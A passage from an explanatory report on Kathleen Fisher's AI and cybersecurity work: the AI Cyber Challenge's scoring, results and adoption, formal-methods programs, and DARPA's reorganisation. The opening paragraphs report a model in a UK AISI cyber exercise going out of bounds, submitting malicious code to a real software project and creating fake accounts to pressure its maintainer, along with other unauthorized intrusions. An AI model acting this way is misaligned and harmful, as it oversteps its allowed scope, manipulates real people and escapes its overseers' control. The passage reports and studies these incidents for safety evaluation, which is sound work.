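The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise of this kind that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the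 model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI's security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers out of the research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

This is close to what Fisher meant by agents run amok, and difficulty with planning did not prevent it. The test conditions made the attack possible, and Anthropic does not offer the public a general-release model with those safeguards off. But the conditions don't explain why a model that had an exercise to finish attacked a stranger.

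She and Turek were right that agents would think about whether they were in a test. They had worried that an agent would recognize a test and behave well until it was over. The danger with Mythos 5 was instead that it often decided the real people it faced were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model's reasons for this were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

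Other evidence suggests that such behavior is uncommon. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for research sabotage by four frontier models and found no confirmed case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems without authorization. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but the search deliberately included all sorts of transcripts, and in many of them the model probably had no opportunity to attack anybody. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of the runs where it had the opportunity.

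Developers have made some progress on control since 2024. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training models on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but those models did no better in separate audits. What a model learns from the right safety training can therefore carry over to very different situations.

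Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Fisher's claim that there was no *reliable* way to control models was still true two years later, at least by the standards of formal methods.

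Fisher's own view had changed little by the time she was running ARIA. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she called AI "obviously game-changing" but warned that it could still do something "very stupid or untrustworthy". She praised an ARIA program that tries to combine AI with formal methods. She also still supported adopting AI, and ARIA's staff were learning to use AI agents in their own work, with human oversight.

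## AI for cyber defense, and the handover, 2023–2026

Fisher's most public AI project was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year prize competition that DARPA announced in August 2023. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the podcast quoted by The Cipher Brief, Fisher traced the idea to a warning that Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress in February 2023. Haines said that if China invaded Taiwan, it would very likely carry out destructive cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure.

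Much of that infrastructure runs on open-source software, which anyone can read, copy and change, and which volunteers often maintain. Fisher wanted to make it less vulnerable "really quickly". She hypothesized that AI could find and fix "a lot of the low-hanging fruit". She told Darktrace that there is "no such thing as perfect security", and that finding flaws alone is not enough. Many utilities are short of money and need repairs more than further reports of problems.

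### How the competition worked

The organizers copied real open-source projects and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws from scratch, basing them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers in its training data.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Most of them competed in it, many for the winning team, and others helped to organize it. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, usually by crashing the program, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. It earned up to one point for judging whether a warning from a code scanner was genuine. It earned up to seven points for correctly grouping the evidence about one flaw, and could lose seven for grouping it incorrectly. The weights reflected how much of a developer's time each kind of answer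 would save or waste. Slow answers earned less, and inaccurate systems lost part of their total.

The AI Cyber Challenge's prizes totaled $29.5 million. ARPA-H, the government's health-research counterpart to DARPA, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the systems into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal and lent experts. Teams could collect their prizes only if they agreed to release their systems as open source.

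### The results, and what the percentages mean

The semifinal in August 2024 tested nearly 40 systems on five software projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final a year later. In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

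| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1, in SQLite | 18 announced; 25 in a later count |
| Real flaws patched | – | 11 announced; 12 in a later count |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Cost per successful submission | – | about $152 |

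Some reports give lower percentages for the final because the organizers first believed they had planted 70 flaws, and later corrected the total to 63. Using the earlier count, Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, announced that teams had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, and outlets such as Cybersecurity Dive repeated these figures. DARPA also wrote incorrectly in its corrected announcement that teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all those planted and 80% of the 54 they identified.

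DARPA's average cost of $152 per "competition task" is much less impressive than it sounds. Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define it as the cost of one success of any kind, such as a crashing input or a correct verdict on a scanner's warning. The slides put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. The seven teams would have had fewer in total even if each had completely solved every planted flaw, so the count apparently includes repeat submissions. One malfunctioning system submitted over 1,200 inputs for the same flaw.

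The runner-up's figures give a better idea of the cost. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company, reported spending $39,600 to run its system, which found 28 flaws and patched 19. That is about $2,100 per patch, not counting the year of engineering that its $2 million semifinal prize was meant to support.

In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast episode, Fisher called the times and costs "game changing" and said that the competition had changed "our understanding of what's possible". She said the competitors had been skeptical at the start and had expected traditional program analysis to win.

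Zhang and colleagues tested how much the AI had added. Using resources similar to those in the competition, they ran each challenge through a fuzzer, a traditional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs until something crashes. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two simple AI agents, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. Standard techniques could therefore handle about half the challenges. This does not undermine Fisher's hypothesis, which was about easy flaws.

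The competitors' systems also found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models. The fuzzer's random changes to a file almost never produce a valid spreadsheet with one malicious entry, but a language model can read the code, work out what a valid file looks like and write a script that makes one. The models were especially good at checking recent changes to a program, which contained 15 of the 22 flaws.

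The scores mostly measured reliability. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Several rival systems broke down partway through. Two of them probably failed because one challenge, the network tool Wireshark, filled about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only the standard techniques and kept running would have finished in the top three.

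The rise from 37% to 86% is also an unreliable measure of a year's progress, because the flaws were different, the teams had more freedom and bigger budgets, and there was no longer a rule that held back systems good at patching but poor at finding flaws. Both percentages also combine every team's results, and no single system did nearly that well.

### What planted flaws can and cannot show

The main advantage of planting flaws is that the organizers know how many there are, so they can measure what share a tool misses, which nobody can do in a real project. Planting flaws also lets them compare systems on the same problems.

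But the 86% figure doesn't measure how many real flaws AI would find, because the organizers chose which flaws to plant, and some were artificial. A few were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a system could fix them by deleting the labeled code.

A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Experts read the two simple agents' patches that had passed all the automatic checks, and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some agents had dealt with an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges. The two top-scoring competition systems did better, but 16–21% of their patches were still wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) similarly reports that 20–40% of 630 AI-written patches were found on review to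 be wrong despite passing automated validation. Fisher built HACMS, her earlier program on provably secure vehicles, around this gap between passing tests and being correct.

The real flaws are harder to count than the artificial ones. DARPA announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics, a firm hired to check the findings before anyone reported them, reproduced 27, but that some were not security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads Office documents, tell users to expect any kind of exception, so they don't treat an input that causes one as a vulnerability. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found another of the 27. Fewer than 27 were therefore new security holes, but Woeste doesn't give the exact number.

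### Who has used the systems

In the September 2025 podcast, Fisher said that people could "just go download" the systems and start patching their software. Six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the competition's cloud computers, which the organizers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Nobody could combine one team's flaw-finder with another team's patcher without rebuilding much of the software.

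Chin and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem, because they were introducing a remedy. Their own comparison lists three systems with standalone versions, and in August 2025 Trail of Bits released one that runs on a laptop. But they are right about the winning system. Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a common framework that lets different systems run on one machine and share results. After moving the winning system onto it, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

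The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. Woeste gives the teams' later totals:

- FuzzingBrain reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36.
- Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, including the web language PHP. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software.

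These results are useful, but they come mostly from the people who built the systems. DARPA has set aside another $1.4 million to pay finalists for getting their technology into critical software. They earn $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 each.

Maintainers' time may now be scarcer than AI that finds bugs. Chin and colleagues note that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug-bounty program after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks said the maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, were very appreciative of the AIxCC teams, but other projects found it too aggressive when strangers introduced themselves with an AI-written patch. The teams discussed reporting the problem first, with the evidence, and attaching the patch for consideration.

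Fisher had also said that these results were "the worst it's ever going to be", and general-purpose models soon proved her right. Zhang and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, as a sign that later systems could be simpler and more independent. Attackers can use better models too, and they don't have to wait for a maintainer's approval.

### Software without the flaws

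AIxCC removes flaws one at a time and cannot show that none are left. Fisher's longer-term aim was software that "does what it's supposed to do and nothing else", and her office funded two programs to get closer to it.

PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is meant to give ordinary engineers the kind of proof tools that mostly specialists used in HACMS. A proof applies to one version of a program, so any update can break it and require someone to repair it. PROVERS funds tools that automate more of this repair and steer engineers toward designs that are easy to verify.

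DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024. HACMS had proved memory safety for its quadcopter, and TRACTOR aims to achieve it by changing the programming language. C leaves memory safety to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects most programs that lack it. Existing tools can translate C into Rust mechanically, but much of their output is marked "unsafe", which switches off some of the protection. TRACTOR aims to produce the code a skilled Rust programmer would write. This is difficult because C code usually doesn't specify which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, so the translator has to work that out.

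AIxCC showed the limits of switching to a safer language. Java already prevents most memory errors, yet 23 of the 63 planted flaws were in Java programs, as were 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA announced. Some of the planted Java flaws let an attacker trick a program into opening the wrong file or running forever, and Rust would not prevent either. Ruling them out takes a specification and a proof, so PROVERS is still needed alongside TRACTOR.

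At the office's open day in November 2024, an audience member objected that "for the last 20 years, we've been hearing about formal methods", and that attacks continued even on systems with plenty of time and money. A speaker from the office, unnamed in DARPA's transcript, replied with a plan to make proofs convenient for the people who buy military software. A military system needs an "authority to operate" before anyone may use it. Getting one takes about half a year of paperwork, much of it about matters such as the programmers' training. Tools based on formal methods could generate the paperwork from the software itself in a day, and do it again after every change. Once a program office had adopted the tools, they could also show which parts of the software most needed replacing with proven code.

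The speaker also wanted more realistic attacks in military exercises, because commanders don't believe written reports about what hackers could do. "Maybe we need to make a plane actually fall out of the sky," the speaker said.

This answers half of the objection well. Program offices have had little reason to pay for proofs whose benefit is that an attack never happens, but they would notice saving six months. However, the speaker didn't name any part of the military that had agreed to the idea. Faster approval also makes the specification matter more, since officials could approve a system in a day based on a proof of the wrong property.

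The office blamed the way it handed over results when asked why earlier programs on resilient software had changed so little. Each program manager had to secure the requirements, funding and users alone. DARPA had since set up a Transition Council, which can give more money to programs that have already worked, and wanted the agency's director to take promising results straight to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

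By 2026 AIxCC had a clearer record of adoption than formal methods, with dozens of confirmed repairs in public software. When ARIA announced Fisher's appointment, it said that some of the world's largest technology companies use the HACMS approach to secure critical systems, but it named none of them. Fisher was more cautious in May 2026, telling ARIA's interviewer that formal methods are "the epitome of trust" but "really hard to work with", which is the problem PROVERS was supposed to solve.

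### After Fisher

Fisher left DARPA around the end of September 2025. The agency still called her the office's director in a podcast it published on September 22, and its page on her successor, Patrick Lincoln, says he took over in October. She went to RAND, a research organization, to run its cybersecurity initiative. On November 19, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government modeled on DARPA, named her as its next chief executive. She started in February 2026.

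Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) suggested that Fisher's background would raise questions about a shift toward defense research. ARIA replied that its mission "stays the same". That seems to be true so far, since none of the seven research areas it announced in August 2026 is about defense.

Two of the seven opportunity spaces continue work Fisher did at DARPA. "Trust Everything, Everywhere" is about what people and machines need to "thrive together". "Nature-Inspired Computation" looks for other ways to scale AI, on the grounds that its energy demands are unsustainable and its data is limited. Fisher and Turek had made a similar argument in 2024. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, Fisher wrote that leading I2O had shown her that successful research agencies "evolve continuously as science evolves".

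She also seems to have learned from DARPA's trouble with handovers. She has asked every ARIA program director for an "impact maximisation plan", which sets out who will take over the research when ARIA's funding ends and why they would want to.

Lincoln, Fisher's successor, came from SRI, a research institute in California, where he led the computing division. His research interests include formal methods, which is also Fisher's specialty. In May 2026 DARPA renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the name under which DARPA funded early work on AI and computer networks in the 1960s. Lincoln said in the announcement (DARPA, 2026) that the name reflects a focus on "first principles".

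IPTO has three areas of work, one fewer than Fisher's office had. Its AI area corresponds to her "proficient AI". In DARPA's *What's in a Name?* (2026), Lincoln's deputy, J.F. Mergen, said "we're not trying to build new foundation models" and that the office would look for gaps in what AI can do. This is close to Fisher's policy of leaving the big models to companies. Lincoln also wants to find successors to today's algorithms that are efficient enough to run on a handheld device instead of a room full of servers.

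The inherent cybersecurity and privacy area continues her work on secure software and gives more prominence to privacy, such as that of medical records. The resilient mega-systems area is new. It covers systems with perhaps a million interacting parts, such as power grids, supply chains and drone swarms, which can behave in ways that nobody designed.

Two of Fisher's areas no longer have their own headings: confidence in the information domain, which included the work on detecting fake media, and advantage in cyber operations. DARPA may not have dropped this work, since the office "will remain true to its information innovation remit", according to the announcement.
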